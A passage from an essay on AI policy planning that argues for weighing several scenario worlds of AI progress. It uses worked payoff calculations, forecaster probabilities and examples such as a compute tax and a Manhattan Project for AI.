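Planning for several worlds instead of two matters most if rapid progress does not arrive by 2030. Planners with only two worlds in view can easily assume that AI will then never transform the world. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. If it doesn't arrive within five years, there is still about a 38% chance that it will by 2038, since (50 − 20)/80 = 0.375. A government that chose retraining for the 2020s might still need broad income support in the 2030s.

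The first comment on Ord's essay accepts a broad range of arrival dates but argues that most people should still focus on early ones. The commenter thinks effort aimed at early arrival does more good, because few people are working on the problem, the risks are greater and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. For the argument to hold at a 20% chance of early arrival, work aimed at early arrival must do at least four times as much good if AI arrives early as work aimed at late arrival would do if it arrives late.

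*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives a reason for the opposite view: money, researchers and knowledge can grow over time. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years, so investing in people early could be very valuable if transformative AI comes late.

### Objections to planning with worlds

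A list of worlds can make it easier for planners to choose the one they like and forget the rest. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Publishing the payoffs for every world makes the omission harder to hide. In the worked example, an official who chooses retraining would have to defend a plan that falls 90 short of the best one if progress is rapid. Critics could ask about that specific number, although publishing it doesn't force anyone to act.

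Detailed stories may also seem more likely than they are. Ord expects trouble for *AI 2027* because many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction, although its authors meant it as an illustration. One author explains in the comments that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He later moved it to 2028, but changing the nearly finished draft would have taken too much work.

Planners can collect probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and they can also check whether this bias would matter. If a vivid story raises an official's probability of rapid progress from 14% to 18%, retraining is still the best plan. If the story raises it to 22%, the official switches to the mixed plan, which does only 3 worse than retraining at the true probability of 14%. Broad income support would do 39 worse, but the official would choose it only if a story raised the probability above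 50%.

Planners don't need separate worlds if the payoff depends on one quantity, as it does for an investor whose return depends only on growth, and nobody can revise the plan later. In that case, a full distribution over that quantity contains everything the decision needs.

Most policies depend on several quantities at once. Growth of 3.4% could come with plentiful jobs or with millions of people out of work, and a distribution for growth alone cannot distinguish the two. If growth in each world follows a bell curve with the economists' combined mean and spread, observing 3.4%, the middle forecast for the rapid world, would leave the probability of that world at only about 12%. A joint distribution of growth, employment, wages and other relevant quantities would contain the missing information, but few people could write one down. Worlds are a manageable approximation to that distribution,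 and a planner can also use them to revise the whole set of forecasts when a sign appears.

### Policies that change which world arrives

In the worked example so far, the government's choice has not affected the pace of AI progress. Suppose instead that the government pays for the mixed plan with a tax on AI computing, which lowers the probability of rapid progress from 27% to 22%. The mixed plan is then worth 0.78 × 30 + 0.22 × 50 = 34.4. Retraining, which leaves the probability at 27%, is worth 31.9, so the mixed plan still appears better.

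This calculation leaves out how good the worlds themselves are, because its payoffs compare each plan only with doing nothing in the same world. That omission didn't matter while the worlds' probabilities were the same under every plan, but now the mixed plan makes one world less likely.

| Value of the rapid world compared with the other, without any plan | Retraining | Mixed plan with the tax |
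|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| The same | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| 100 worse | 31.9 | 39.4 |

If the rapid world is better by more than 50, retraining becomes the best plan, because the tax lowers the chance of reaching that world too much. The government has to decide whether it wants rapid progress before it can choose between the plans.

The real stakes could be much larger than the payoffs in the example. On Karger and colleagues' figures, US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid world and $43.7 trillion under the unconditional forecast. A 1-percentage-point change in the probability of an extra $11 trillion is worth $110 billion in that year alone. But the median LEAP expert thinks an AI catastrophe is 4 percentage points more likely in the rapid world. If a policy noticeably affects AI progress, that effect could outweigh everything else the policy does.

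The survey's Manhattan Project for AI may be such a policy. Economists expected it to add 0.3 percentage points to growth unconditionally but only 0.2 points in the rapid world. One possible reason is that the project would make rapid progress more likely, which one economist gave as a reason to expect higher growth. That effect adds nothing to a forecast that already assumes rapid progress. If the project adds 0.2 points in every world, and growth is about 1 point higher in the rapid world than otherwise, the project would have to raise the probability of rapid progress by about 10 percentage points to explain the remaining 0.1. Another possible reason is that extra public money might achieve less when AI is already advancing quickly.

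Governments can also change what happens within a world. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to rivals. Such rules could give people more time to find other work without changing AI's capabilities. Planners would then need to revise the object forecasts but could keep the world forecast.

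A town council planning a retraining centre can treat the world probabilities as fixed. A national government considering a large research programme or a tax on computing should ask for a separate world forecast under each option. For example, Karger and colleagues asked for the probabilities of the three worlds if the Manhattan Project went ahead. As in conditional markets, forecasters may treat the decision as a sign of what the government knows. To isolate the effect of the policy, organisers could ask forecasters to imagine that the government chose the policy by lottery.
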